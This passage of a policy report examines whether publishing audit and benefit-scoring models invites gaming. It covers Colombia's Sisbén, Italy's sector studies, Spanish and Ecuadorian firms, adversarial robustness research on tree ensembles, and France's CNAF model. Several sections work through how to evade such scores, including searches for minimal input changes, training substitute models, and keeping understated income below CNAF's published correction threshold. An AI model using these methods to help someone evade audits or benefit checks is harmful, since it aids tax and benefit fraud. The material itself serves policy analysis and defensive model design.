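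Karisma's complaint about the 2003 study seems fair, but Camacho and Conover have since supplied much of the evidence it lacked. It is less clear whether their findings still apply, because the system no longer accepts a false score or a false minimum wage typed in by a municipal clerk, which rules out two of the methods used in the 1990s. People can still give false answers. Lopez reports that nearly half of Colombian workers have informal jobs, and there may be no payroll or pension records for checking the earnings they report. The department would have a stronger case for keeping secret the weight it gives those workers' reported earnings than for keeping secret its reasons for choosing each variable.

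The 2003 study also proposed adding questions that don't affect the score, so that people can't tell which ones do. But the Indonesian television question didn't affect the score either, and some households apparently hid their televisions anyway, so adding such questions might make answers less accurate.

Colombia's formula was still confidential in August 2025, according to Fundación Karisma's *Comentarios* (2025), and a national income register that Congress created in 2023 will also use a confidential algorithm.

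### Italy's sector studies

In 1998 Italy introduced sector studies (*studi di settore*) for small firms and self-employed people. Each business entered details such as staff, premises and costs into official software called Gerico, which calculated the turnover expected of a similar business. Those that reported less faced a higher risk of an audit. The tax agency kept some of the method secret, but each business knew its expected turnover before it filed.

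A target of this kind affects businesses differently. Imagine three bakeries, each with an expected turnover of €100,000:

| True turnover | Reported without a target | Reported with a target | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| €150,000 | €70,000 | €100,000 | +€30,000 |
| €150,000 | €120,000 | €100,000 | −€20,000 |
| €80,000 | €80,000 | €100,000 | +€20,000 |

Total reported turnover rises by €30,000, but only the first bakery has become more honest. The second has learned that it can safely hide more turnover. The third is paying tax on money it never earned, to avoid the trouble of an audit. All three would appear in the data as firms bunching at the target.

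*Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio and Paradisi, 2022) examined 26.6 million sector study files from 2007 to 2016 and found that reported turnover bunched heavily at the expected figure. The amount of bunching was related to signs of evasion, opportunities to evade and the tax at stake, so much of it was probably false reporting rather than a change in actual sales.

Di Gregorio and Paradisi point out that, in early economic theory, the state gains by publishing its audit threshold. An agency that can commit to auditing only people who report less than a set amount doesn't waste audits on those who report more, and it gives everyone else a clear reason to report that amount. The theory assumes that taxpayers care only about expected gains and losses. Italy later phased in a reform that widened the gap in audit risk between firms below their targets and firms above them.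 Average reported profits rose in the sectors the reform covered, even though firms above their targets had less reason to report honestly.

Two smaller studies looked at a different part of the Italian rules. Until 2005, small businesses that adopted stricter accounting standards knew they had a particularly low chance of an audit. Santoro and Fiorio (2011), in *Taxpayer Behavior When Audit Rules Are Known*, examined 23,000 manufacturing firms in the 2005 tax year and found that taxpayers tended to report less when they knew their audit risk was lower. The study compares different firms in a single year, so other differences between them may partly explain the result.

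The government abolished the special treatment in 2006, which allowed a better test. Santoro (2017), in *Do small businesses respond to a change in tax audit rules?*, followed 71,000 businesses from 2005 to 2008. Reported turnover and profits both rose among the firms most likely to think the change had raised their audit risk. The rise in profits matters most because it means these firms did not cancel out their extra turnover by reporting extra costs. Together the two studies suggest that telling people they are safe from audit reduces tax revenue and telling them they are at risk increases it, much as Alm and McKee found in the laboratory.

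Italy replaced the sector studies with reliability indices (ISA) from the 2018 tax year. These give each business a score from 1 to 10, and high scores bring advantages such as lighter checks. Although Italy had seen firms bunch at the sector studies' disclosed target for 20 years, it still lets businesses calculate their score with official software before they file.

### Firms in Spain and Ecuador

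Spain's tax agency has a special unit that monitors companies with more than €6 million in annual revenue. In their 2018 article *Under the Radar*, Miguel Almunia and David Lopez-Rodriguez found that many more firms than expected reported revenue just below that figure. This pattern was stronger in industries where sales leave more of a paper trail. Close monitoring may be most effective when there are documents to compare, which would give those firms more reason to stay below the threshold.

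A firm could stay below €6 million by turning down orders, which would be a loss to the economy, or by leaving some sales off its books. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez attribute the bunching below the threshold mainly to underreporting. They also calculate that Spain would gain substantially from extending the stricter monitoring to smaller firms, which is a different remedy from hiding the threshold. Hiding it would be difficult anyway, since firms would notice which competitors dealt with the special unit.

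The firms in Ecuador described earlier, which corrected their revenue after a warning, had no threshold to stay below. They kept their tax bills down by claiming more costs. Suppose one of them added $100,000 of revenue and, like the average firm, $96,000 of costs. Its taxable profit would rise by only $4,000, so at a 25 per cent tax rate it would owe another $1,000 instead of $25,000.

Carrillo and colleagues studied amendments to returns that the firms had already filed. The year was over, so the firms could change only what they reported, not what they had bought or sold. The new costs had gone unmentioned for years and then rose almost exactly in step with revenue, which looks more like an attempt to keep the tax bill where it was than an honest correction. Some of them may still have been genuine, because a shop that sells goods off the books often buys them off the books too, and declaring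 the sales gives it a reason to declare the purchases.

### Formula, cut-off or unverified answers

The four countries disclosed different things, which helps to separate the possible causes.

| Country | What people knew | Cut-off | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | The whole formula (officials) | 47 points | False answers and scores |
| Italy | Each firm's expected turnover | The expected turnover | Reports at the target, some of them more honest |
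| Spain | The size at which monitoring tightens | €6 million | Revenue reported just below the line |
| Ecuador | That other records showed more revenue | None | Higher revenue, offset by higher costs |

Spanish firms bunched at a cut-off without knowing any scoring formula, so a sharp cut-off with consequences is enough to produce gaming. Ecuadorian firms had neither a formula nor a cut-off, but they still protected themselves by changing a figure that the authority couldn't check. Colombia had a cut-off and unverified answers from the start, but the break in scores appeared only after officials received the formula. This is the best evidence among these cases that knowing the formula made a difference, though the public's growing interest in low scores may also have contributed.

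All four cases involved unverified information. Publishing a rule is riskier when the result depends on such information, whether it comes from the people being checked or, as in Colombia, from officials with an interest in the result.

Replacing the cut-off with a gradual reduction may also help. One point on the Colombian score could decide whether a family got insurance. If support had tapered off between 40 and 55 points, the family on 48.15 would have gained only a little by lowering its score by a point, though many more families would have had a small reason to try.

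Since DIF has no fixed cut-off, publishing it would probably have a result similar to Ecuador's, with taxpayers shifting amounts to lines that add less to the score. The IRS would need its random audits to detect this.

These cases probably make gaming after disclosure look more common than it is. Economists can more easily publish a study of a sudden break in the data than one of a formula that became known without any visible effect. Newspaper reports of politicians trading Sisbén interviews for votes had also drawn attention to the problem Camacho and Conover studied. Di Gregorio and Paradisi list Australia, Greece, Mexico, France and Israel as other countries that disclose some of their audit rules. They believed theirs was the first evidence on a disclosed threshold that gives firms partial protection from audits, so there is little evidence on whether similar disclosures caused trouble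 elsewhere.

The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because gaming that doesn't involve a cut-off, or that takes people well past it, is hard to see in administrative records. The 45,000 Colombians who all scored 31 did not contribute to the break at 47, and Camacho and Conover found them only by searching for identical answers.

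## How well tree ensembles withstand altered inputs

Colombia's poverty score was a table of points that a clerk could add up by hand. Many newer scoring models, such as the one Rotterdam used to pick welfare recipients for investigation, are tree ensembles. These are too complicated to work through by hand, but a computer with the model file can search for input changes that lower a score. Since about 2015, computer scientists have measured how small those changes can be and have tried to train ensembles that resist them. They have mostly tested on images, spam, medical records and loan applications, so their results are only a rough guide to tax returns and benefit claims.

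### Why the score moves in steps

Tree ensembles are popular for tabular data, which are data arranged in rows and columns. A tax return, for example, mixes dollar amounts, dates and categories. A tree can use them all without converting them to a common scale, because each step only checks which side of a threshold a value falls on. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reports that random forests and boosted trees often beat neural networks on such data, mainly because they cope well with inputs that differ in kind and depend on each other. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Hongge Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that XGBoost, a widely used program for boosting trees, was used in 17 of the 29 winning entries that the competition site Kaggle described on its blog in 2015. Some recent neural networks are about as accurate as tree ensembles on tabular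 data.

The thresholds also make the score move in steps. Here is an invented ensemble of three small trees for business tax returns. The agency adds up the points from the trees and checks any return that scores 5 or more.

| Tree | Questions | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A | Are expenses above 60% of takings? | Yes: 3. No: 1 |
| B | Are vehicle costs above $5,000? If so, are expenses above 40% of takings? | Yes to both: 2. Yes, then no: 1. No to the first: 0 |
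| C | Are charitable gifts above $2,000? If not, are expenses above 75% of takings? | Yes to either: 1. No to both: 0 |

A business with takings of $50,000 claims expenses of $30,200, or 60.4 per cent of takings. These include $8,000 for vehicles, and the owner also reports $500 in gifts. The trees give 3, 2 and 0 points, a total of 5, so the agency checks the return. If the owner had claimed $200 less in other expenses, tree A would have given 1 point instead of 3, and the agency would not have checked the return. If she had claimed $7,300 more, the score would still have been 5.

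A logistic regression reacts differently to the same changes. Suppose its total is

*s* = 0.05 × expenses (as a percentage of takings) + 0.1 × vehicle costs + 0.2 × gifts − 5

with vehicle costs and gifts in thousands of dollars. As before, the formula 1 / (1 + e^−*s*) turns *s* into a probability.

| Expenses claimed | Points from the trees | Probability from the logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
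| $30,000 | 3 | 25.0% |
| $30,200 | 5 | 25.4% |
| $37,500 | 5 | 41.3% |

If the agency checked everyone above 20 per cent, the owner would have to cut her expenses by about $3,100 to avoid a check. If it checked everyone above 25 per cent, $200 would just be enough. A logistic regression therefore makes small changes nearly useless except to people who are already close to the cut-off. This matters for an agency that ranks returns, as the IRS does. A $200 change would barely move the business in a ranking by probability, whereas losing two points out of five could move it down past many other returns.

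In a real ensemble with hundreds of trees, each step is usually smaller, but there are far more thresholds, and someone who changes several inputs slightly can cross many at once. The DIF formula Hiniker described has similar steps, because the points for each entry depend on the zone it falls in.

### Searching for the smallest change

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, worked out how to find the smallest change that flips an ensemble's decision. If *c*(*x*) is the decision for inputs *x*, they look for the altered inputs *x*′ that make

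*d*(*x*, *x*′) as small as possible, while *c*(*x*′) ≠ *c*(*x*)

Here *d* is the size of the change. It might be the number of inputs that differ, the sum of the differences, or the largest single difference.

One method gives each question in the trees a yes-or-no variable. The answers have to be consistent, so expenses can't be both below 40 per cent of takings and above 60. Each tree has to end in exactly one result, and the points have to add up to a total on the other side of the cut-off. Standard optimisation software then looks for the set of answers that meets these conditions with the smallest change to the inputs.

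Kantchelian and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly for every large ensemble. Even finding out whether any case could score on the other side of the cut-off is NP-hard. Their proof starts from a logic puzzle in which true-or-false variables must satisfy a list of conditions. It turns each condition into a small tree, so that the ensemble's total is positive only if the variables meet every condition.

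This shouldn't reassure an agency much, because a cheat only needs a change that is cheap enough, not the cheapest one. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) compared a quick search with one that always finds the cheapest successful change. The changes found by the quick search cost 1.8 times the minimum on average, but in the median case they cost the minimum.

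Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven models that tell a handwritten 2 from a handwritten 6. The tree ensembles were among the most accurate. Boosted trees misclassified 0.25 per cent of the test images and a random forest 0.20 per cent, against 1.5 per cent for logistic regression. The researchers then altered 100 images that every model had classified correctly. The tree ensembles were the easiest to fool, by every measure of how large an alteration was needed.

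The test probably exaggerates the problem for a tax score, because a search can change any of the 784 pixels in each image. Hiniker's formulas used only 10 to 15 entries, and employers or banks may report some of the figures on a return.

### Training trees to resist changes

Kantchelian and colleagues added more than 11 million altered, correctly labelled images to the training data, a technique known as adversarial training. Their boosted trees became slightly more accurate and were now the hardest of all the models to fool by changing a few pixels. But they also became easier to fool with small changes spread across the image. A tax-scoring model with the same weakness would catch one large false deduction but miss a little padding on every line.

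Hongge Chen and colleagues changed how the software chooses thresholds. Ordinary training picks the threshold that best separates the good cases from the bad, even if many cases lie right beside it. Their method picks the threshold that would separate them best if nearby cases moved in the most damaging way. In their illustration with ten cases, one threshold gets eight right, but all ten are close enough to cross it, so its accuracy could fall to zero. Another gets only seven right, but it still gets seven right however the cases are moved.

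Trying every combination of moves would take too long, so for boosted trees Hongge Chen and colleagues consider only four: none of the cases near the threshold move, all of them move to its left, all of them move to its right, or the cases on each side swap places. Across 11 data sets, the average change needed to fool the model was 1.15 to 5.2 times larger than with ordinary training. Accuracy fell from 96.5 to 88.0 per cent on genetic sequences and from 76.0 to 70.9 per cent on a large physics data set, but it didn't fall on two sets of images and rose slightly on two small medical data sets.

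*Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) shows how to guarantee a limit on the effect of altered inputs. The method adds up the worst result each tree could give after a change of a certain size. If the owner in the example can change her expenses by up to 5 per cent of takings and her vehicle costs by up to $1,000, the lowest she can get is 1 point from tree A, 2 from tree B and 0 from tree C, so her total can't fall below 3. If the agency checked everyone with 3 points or more, it could be certain that no such change would get her out of a check. With a cut-off of 5, it couldn't be certain.

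The guarantee can be too pessimistic because one tree might give its lowest score when expenses are low and another when they are high, and no return can have both. During training, Andriushchenko and Hein choose each new tree to reduce the errors that remain possible under this worst-case calculation. The table shows the percentage of cases that different boosted trees got wrong, first with the original data and then after the most damaging changes.

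| Training method | Diabetes | Breast cancer | Genetic sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.7 → 55.2 | 0.7 → 81.0 | 3.4 → 37.6 |
| Adding altered cases | 26.6 → 46.8 | 0.0 → 27.0 | 10.9 → 24.8 |
| Worst-case thresholds | 22.1 → 40.3 | 0.7 → 13.1 | 10.2 → 24.2 |
| Guaranteed limit | 27.3 → 35.7 | 0.7 → 6.6 | 6.9 → 21.3 |

The search could move each input by up to 5 per cent of its range for diabetes, 30 per cent for breast cancer and 2.5 per cent for genetic sequences. The guaranteed method made the fewest errors on altered inputs in all three data sets, but it made more errors than ordinary training on unaltered inputs in two of them. The difference for diabetes is uncertain because it amounts to only seven people in a test set of 154.

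If each tree has only one split, the worst case can be calculated exactly and quickly, one input at a time. DIF's zones have the same structure. If the current formulas still use them, the IRS could calculate how far each return's score would fall if the taxpayer changed every entry by a given amount.

Agencies may also prefer a model that people can read. Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, train single trees only four questions deep, which have at most 16 possible results and would fit on a page. The agency can set how far and in which direction each input could move. It can also assume that only the bad cases, or only some of them, change their inputs, which fits tax better than assuming that honest people will also falsify their returns. On 14 data sets, the trees' average accuracy after the most damaging changes was about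 77 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for ordinary trees. Vos and Verwer (2021), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, found the best possible robust trees and showed that existing quick methods came close to them.

### Giving each input its own cost

Most of these tests let every input change by the same fraction of its range. On a tax return, that treats wages reported by an employer like expenses that nobody else reports. It also treats claiming fewer expenses, which raises the person's tax, like claiming more. Kireev and colleagues point out that the size of a change has no clear meaning for some inputs. If a fraud detector uses the type of device that sent a payment, there is no sensible way to decide whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is a small change. They argue that researchers should measure what the change costs the person making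 it.

In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Yizheng Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained boosted trees to detect spam links on Twitter, taking into account how hard each input is for spammers to change. They sorted changes to 25 inputs into four levels of difficulty, rating increases and decreases separately. A spammer can easily add hashtags, for example, but has little control over how far apart the servers behind a link are. They trained the trees on the assumption that spammers can change the easy inputs a lot and the hard ones little or not at all.

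The table compares some of the trained models. The last column gives the average cost of fooling each model, as a multiple of the cost of fooling the ordinary model.

| Training | Accuracy | Harmless links flagged | Cost of fooling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.9% | 1 |
| Separate costs, small changes | 98.2% | 2.1% | 9.9 |
| Separate costs, medium changes | 96.5% | 4.1% | 10.6 |
| Separate costs, largest changes | 93.9% | 9.6% | 3.4 |
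| Equal changes, small | 96.6% | 5.5% | 8.0 |
| Equal changes, medium | 94.5% | 7.3% | 13.3 |

Yizheng Chen and colleagues highlight the model that is 10.6 times as costly to fool, but the one trained against smaller changes looks like a better choice for most purposes, since it gives nearly the same protection and flags half as many harmless links. If a benefit office saw the same pattern, the model trained against smaller changes would send 210 of every 10,000 honest claimants for a check, while the highlighted model would send 410. Training against even larger changes made the model less accurate and easier to fool. The best equal-changes model in the table was the hardest to fool, but it flagged 7.3 per cent of harmless links.

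Kireev and colleagues also let the gain from fooling the model vary, whereas the basic game of strategic classification treats approval as worth the same to everyone. A person who stands to gain $10,000 can afford to spend more on avoiding detection than one who stands to gain $100, so a model that protects every case equally may protect the high-value ones too little. Kireev and colleagues found that training with the same spending limit for everyone did little to protect a home-loan model against people who weighed costs against gains, and in some versions it increased their profit. Letting the limit rise with the gain worked better. One version still allowed large profits, but it cut the success rate of attempts to fool the model by 40 per cent without making the model less accurate.

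Their training method doesn't work on tree ensembles, though, because it needs a score that changes smoothly with the inputs. An agency that uses trees could combine their idea with the method of Yizheng Chen and colleagues by assuming that people with more at stake can make larger changes.

An even simpler defence is to remove every input that people can change. Kireev and colleagues measured what this costs:

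| Task | Accuracy with all inputs | Accuracy without changeable inputs | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Detecting fraudulent payments | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Predicting home loan defaults | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

The bot detector lost almost no accuracy when its inputs were altered, so it needed nothing more complicated. The loan model lost most of its advantage over guessing, because Kireev and colleagues assumed that applicants could change 28 of its 33 inputs. A tax score for sole proprietors would probably perform more like the loan model, since so much of the return is the owner's own account of the business.

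All these methods need an estimate of what each change costs. If an agency assumes that changes are cheaper than they really are, its model will still resist gaming but may lose accuracy. If it assumes they are more expensive, people can get past the model at a profit. The searches also count any affordable change that alters the decision as a failure of the model, even when the new decision is right. If a taxpayer avoided a check by removing a false deduction, for example, that would count as a failure even though the taxpayer would then pay the tax owed.

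### Recent tests on loans and security data

Several recent tests cover neural networks, which some organisations now use instead of trees for tabular data. Simonetto and colleagues tested five kinds of network on 1.2 million loan records. They searched only for changes that kept each application consistent, so the instalments, for example, still had to fit the size of the loan. The table shows accuracy before and after the changes.

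| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% → 7.9% | 73.9% → 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% → 0.0% | 69.5% → 63.0% |
| STG | 66.4% → 53.6% | 15.6% → 12.1% |
| VIME | 67.0% → 2.4% | 65.5% → 10.4% |
| TabNet | 67.4% → 0.4% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

With ordinary training, all five models were about equally accurate on unaltered applications, so a bank that tested only that would not have known that four of them would collapse on altered ones. Adversarial training prevented the collapse in TabTransformer and RLN and also made them more accurate on unaltered applications. It barely helped VIME, and it made STG and TabNet much worse.

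Data with many links between inputs were much harder to exploit. On a malware data set with 24,222 inputs, most of them tied to others, no ordinary network lost more than two percentage points. Tax agencies create similar links for figures that employers and banks also report.

TabularBench did not test tree ensembles, so it can't show whether they would have done better on the loan data. Kireev and colleagues compared model types on the payments data. Their search for altered inputs could fool TabNet in nearly every case. The search's success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower, but that model was only 62 per cent accurate to begin with. Attackers could also fool boosted trees at a profit.

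The steps in a tree's score can also mislead the people testing it. One common test changes each input very slightly and measures the change in the score. If the input is in the middle of a flat stretch, the score stays the same and the model looks safe. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, a 2026 study of cybersecurity models, found that XGBoost looked robust under a test of this kind but was highly vulnerable to a random search that made larger changes. The study also reports that retraining XGBoost on altered cases reduced its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. The same remedy made a random forest for detecting phishing worse at handling moderate changes.

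No type of model seems most robust on every kind of data. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), kernel machines, which score a case by its similarity to past cases, resisted changes better than a neural network on phishing and bank marketing data but worse on census income data. Robustness is also harder to prove for financial data than for images. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) notes that methods for proving it often become impractical when a model has many inputs of different kinds with different limits on how they can change.

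None of these studies tested a tax or benefit model, and all of them used a computer to search for damaging changes to the inputs. Real people may do much less harm. In the Kenya experiment, participants exploited the ordinary rules far less than the researchers had predicted.

### How far secrecy protects an ensemble

A computer search needs some access to the model. The exact method of Kantchelian and colleagues needs the whole file. The search by Kireev and colleagues works without the file, but it has to submit thousands of trial cases and get a score for each. Other methods need only the final decision. Hongge Chen and colleagues used one of these to fool boosted trees, and *Boundary on the Table* (2025) reports that another works on both tree-based models and neural networks. An agency that kept the file secret but offered an unlimited online score calculator would therefore lose much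 of the protection that secrecy was meant to give.

People with that kind of access could also copy the model, which is easy for a logistic regression if they can see exact scores. The one in the example has three weights and a constant, so they could calculate all four from the scores of four suitably different returns. A tree ensemble is harder to copy exactly, because each score reveals the result for only one combination of steps. The three invented trees have 16 combinations, but a model with ten inputs and 50 thresholds on each could have more than 100 million billion.

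However, a rough copy may be good enough. Somebody can train a substitute model on whatever answers they have collected, look for changes that fool the substitute, and hope these also fool the original. Kireev and colleagues describe an earlier method by Levy and colleagues that used a substitute this way.

Changes that fool one model often fool another, even one of a very different kind. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) altered intensive care records until they fooled TabICL, a general-purpose neural network for tables, then gave the same records to an XGBoost model, which predicted only 56.7 per cent of them correctly. TabularBench's networks, which are generally about as accurate as XGBoost, got 72 to 80 per cent right on an unaltered version of these data, so the changes probably reduced XGBoost's accuracy a great deal. But the results varied widely with the data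 and the pair of models, and a cheat would not know in advance whether a particular change would fool the second model.

Taxpayers are in a much weaker position than these researchers. They get at most one answer a year, so a search that needs thousands of answers would take thousands of years. Each answer also tells them little. When the IRS audits only about one return in 200, taxpayers who escape an audit learn very little about their return's score. Those who are audited don't learn much more, since their return may have been selected by another program or at random, and a human classifier may have rejected similar returns.

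A tax preparer with 10,000 clients would see about 50 audits a year at that rate. That might be enough to notice that the IRS often questions large vehicle costs, but far too few to find a threshold at 60 per cent of takings among hundreds of others. Benefit claimants may get answers faster, because the DWP usually decides on a flagged advance within days. An organised group using many identities could also make repeated attempts, much as the fraudster in Kenya did. The DWP's random referrals make this harder, because nobody outside the department can tell whether the model caused a delay.

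Someone could build a substitute model without answers from the agency if they had enough past cases with known results, such as the DIF audit data that Congress protected. A tax software company has millions of returns but knows the audit results for only a few of them.

For an ensemble, secrecy mainly protects the exact thresholds, which people would struggle to guess or find by trial and error. If the model file leaked, the agency could retrain the model on new audits, and many of the thresholds would move. But changes that fool one model often fool another, so some of the tricks people had found with the leaked file would probably still work.

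## France's benefit-check score before and after publication

France's family benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), refused for years to release the model it was using to choose claimants for checks. In January 2026 it replaced that model and published the new one's code and weights. The new model is a logistic regression, so claimants can now work out how each fact about their household affects the score.

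### What CNAF predicts and how it uses the result

CNAF and its local offices pay benefits to 13.8 million households, based largely on what claimants declare about their income, work and family. These benefits cover about 32.3 million people, including 13.5 million children, according to a court application that Amnesty International (2024) published.

Every month, a program estimates the probability that CNAF has overpaid each household by at least €600 in total over at least six months. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains that the six-month minimum avoids checks on errors that would have disappeared anyway. The model ignores underpayments because most get corrected without a targeted check. CNAF estimates that 10 per cent of underpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 60 per cent of overpayments.

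CNAF trained the model on 12,000 files that it drew at random and checked in 2022 and 2023. Of these, 18 per cent contained a large, long-running overpayment. CNAF chose logistic regression to make the model easier to understand. From the start, it excluded nationality, sex, address, earlier checks and records of how claimants use its website. It kept other sensitive facts, such as children's ages, only if the benefit rules could explain a link with overpayments.

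CNAF carried out 31.5 million checks in 2024, but 92 per cent were automatic corrections based on other organisations' data. The score led to 166,000 checks, which were under 1 per cent of the total but 46 per cent of the in-person checks, the most intrusive kind. Staff classed the result as fraud in 7 per cent of the score-based checks. CNAF says these checks are meant to find mistakes in declarations, intentional or not.

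The new score combines two models because in March 2025 CNAF began filling in the quarterly income declarations for the minimum income benefit and the in-work benefit with figures from employers and other agencies. The first model, which has 17 variables, covers the months before the change, and the second, which has 11, covers the months after it. CNAF weights the two by the number of months each covers in the past two years, so the second model will determine the whole score from March 2027.

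### From refusals to publication

The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net took its request for the source code to France's commission on access to official documents in 2022. In March 2023, CNAF released parts of the code for old versions of the model. The group also has the variables and odds ratios for the 2010 and 2014 versions, but CNAF did not release the version then in use, built in 2018. In November 2023, the group published a report alleging that the score discriminates against the poorest claimants. The deputy Catherine Couturier then raised the accusation in parliament in *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*.

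In October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn CNAF's refusal to stop using the score. La Quadrature du Net (2026) reports that ten more have since joined them.

By November 2025, CNAF had set up an ethics committee that includes outside experts and claimants' representatives. Minutes from one of its working groups, CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), record a recommendation to explain the model widely, to limit suspicion and allow an informed debate. They don't mention gaming, and the only concern they record about releasing information is that figures on single parents' errors might revive old accusations that these parents hide work or a partner.

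On 15 January 2026 CNAF published an explanatory note and four programs. Two contain the weights, one looks for corrections to the income on pre-filled forms, and one combines the two models. CNAF has disclosed the inputs and weights, which Britain's DWP withholds for its advances model. CNAF has no single national cut-off to disclose, because staff in each local office work from a list ranked by score.

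CNAF filed a court brief on 20 January that still defended the secrecy of the disputed code and did not mention the publication, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*. On 28 January, the claimants asked for the 2018 model, which CNAF was using when the dispute began, and two days later they had no answer. They had a manual for the model but said they had never seen its variables and weights.

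The risk of gaming can hardly justify keeping the 2018 model secret now that CNAF no longer uses it. Nobody needs the old weights to guess the new ones, which are already public. The claimants can still use the old weights, because they are challenging a decision CNAF made while the 2018 model was in force.

La Quadrature du Net expected a public hearing in spring 2026. It is unclear whether the court has ruled. The case is mainly about whether CNAF may score claimants at all, so even a ruling against CNAF might not establish a general duty to publish such models.

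### One family's score

Take an invented family with a partner who doesn't work and a 20-year-old at home. It receives €700 a month in benefits, including €260 of in-work benefit. In the second model, each of these facts multiplies the odds of a long, large overpayment:

1.3 (partner without work) × 2.1 (child over 19) × 1.8 (total benefits of €200 to €1,400) × 2.6 (in-work benefit above €250) ≈ 12.8

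Suppose a household with none of these characteristics had a 5 per cent chance of such an overpayment (an invented figure), or odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying these odds by 12.8, which comes from CNAF's four factors, gives odds of about 0.67, or a probability of 40 per cent.

The table shows how the family could lower its score, and what the score would then be.

| Input | Who can verify it | A way to lower the score | New score |
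|---|---|---|---|
| Partner without work | Employers report wages, but CNAF has less evidence of who lives as a couple | Hide the partner, which is fraud | 34% |
| Child over 19 | The child's age is on record, but CNAF may have to take the parents' word that the child lives at home | Remove the child from the claim and lose any benefits that depend on the child | 24% |
| In-work benefit | CNAF calculates it, largely from income that employers report | Reduce the average to just under €250, at a cost of slightly more than €10 a month | 34% |
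| Total benefits | CNAF pays them | Give up more than €500 a month, keeping only €150 to €200 of in-work benefit | 22% |

Most of these changes would be expensive or easy to detect. Giving up €10 a month is cheap, but the state loses money only if the family has an overpayment that a check would have found. Hiding a partner is the most worrying of the four, because it can also raise a family's benefits. CNAF acknowledges in its *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025) that claimants still know more than it does about whether they live as a couple. But people had a financial incentive to hide a partner before the weights were public, and the factor of 1.3 adds little to that incentive.

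The family could also lower its score honestly. CNAF says it uses the factor of 1.3 because couples forget to report that a partner has gone back to work. If that has happened here, reporting the job would change the factor to 0.8 and, other things equal, lower the score to 29 per cent. In explaining the factor for older children, CNAF also says that a child stops counting as a dependant after earning more than 55 per cent of the minimum wage. Some parents may not know this, so the explanation could prompt them to comply.

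### Corrections to pre-filled income

Claimants have much more control over another input in the second model. They can change a pre-filled income figure if they think it is wrong. The model multiplies the odds by 2.9 for households that have done this on at least two quarterly declarations, lowering their declared income by more than €150 a month on average, unless a specialist unit has checked the corrections. (The threshold is given as "more than two" declarations in CNAF's table of weights, but as at least two in its text and the committee's minutes.) No other factor in the model is larger, and this one would raise the invented family's score from 40 to 66 per cent.

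Someone who wanted to cheat could use the published figure of €150. Suppose each euro of hidden income brings in another 40 cents of benefit. A claimant who understated her income by €140 a month would be overpaid €56 a month. The total overpayment would pass €600 after 11 months without triggering the factor of 2.9. As with the plumber's expenses, publication could also reduce the amount some people take, since someone who had been hiding €300 a month might cut it to €140.

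The same information could discourage an honest claimant from correcting an error. Suppose her employer's data overstate her income by €200 a month. If her benefit falls by 40 cents for each extra euro of income, leaving the error in place would cost her €80 a month, or €480 over two quarters. Correcting it would get her the money, but she would know that it could also make an inspection much more likely.

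CNAF told its ethics committee that corrections are very rare and usually wrong, though it acknowledged that the pre-filled data are sometimes wrong too, mostly because information arrives late. CNAF's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026) reports that claimants accept 96 per cent of the forms unchanged. The reform covers 6.4 million recipients, so if each files once a quarter, about 256,000 forms a quarter include a request for a change. Even if only one request in ten were justified, more than 25,000 people a quarter would have a real error to correct. Not all of these errors would be large or repeated enough to trigger the factor, but people who have heard only that corrections raise the score might not know that.

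CNAF could reduce this problem without hiding anything if the specialist unit promptly checked all large, repeated corrections. This would catch false corrections and protect honest claimants, because the factor doesn't apply to corrections the unit has checked. At the moment, a claimant's score can depend on whether the unit has checked her file yet.

The factor is also uncertain because CNAF's 12,000 files cover October 2021 to March 2023, before anyone received a pre-filled form. CNAF seems to have compared what people declared on the old forms with what employers reported, and treated a shortfall as if it were a correction to a pre-filled figure. In the sample, 48 per cent of households with repeated shortfalls had a long, large overpayment, against 16 per cent of the others. That gives a raw odds ratio of about 4.8, which falls to 2.9 after adjusting for the other variables. But someone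 who sees the employer's figure and changes it may be quite different from someone who forgot a bonus on a blank form. They are more likely to have a good reason, or to be lying deliberately, so the true factor could be lower or higher than 2.9.

### The discrimination arguments

Publication gave CNAF's critics new material, but their main statistical argument predates it. The Defender of Rights, an independent public watchdog, sent observations to the court in October 2025. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique* quotes the watchdog as concluding that CNAF had not shown that checking some protected groups more often was necessary and appropriate. CNAF had therefore not ruled out indirect discrimination, the watchdog concluded, in which a rule doesn't mention a group but puts its members at a disadvantage without sufficient justification.

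The claimant organisations' best figures come from an internal CNAF study of the same month, which compares the highest-scoring households with all benefit claimants. CNAF gave the study to its ethics committee, on which some of the organisations sit, and the organisations used it in court. Disclosure to a small group thus produced important evidence three months before CNAF published any of the new model's weights.

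The figures for single parents show the problem:

| Group of households | Single parents' share |
|---|---|
| All claimants | About 16% |
| Households with a long, large overpayment | 27% |
| Top 5% of scores, second new model | 40% |
| Top 5% of scores, first new model | 43% |
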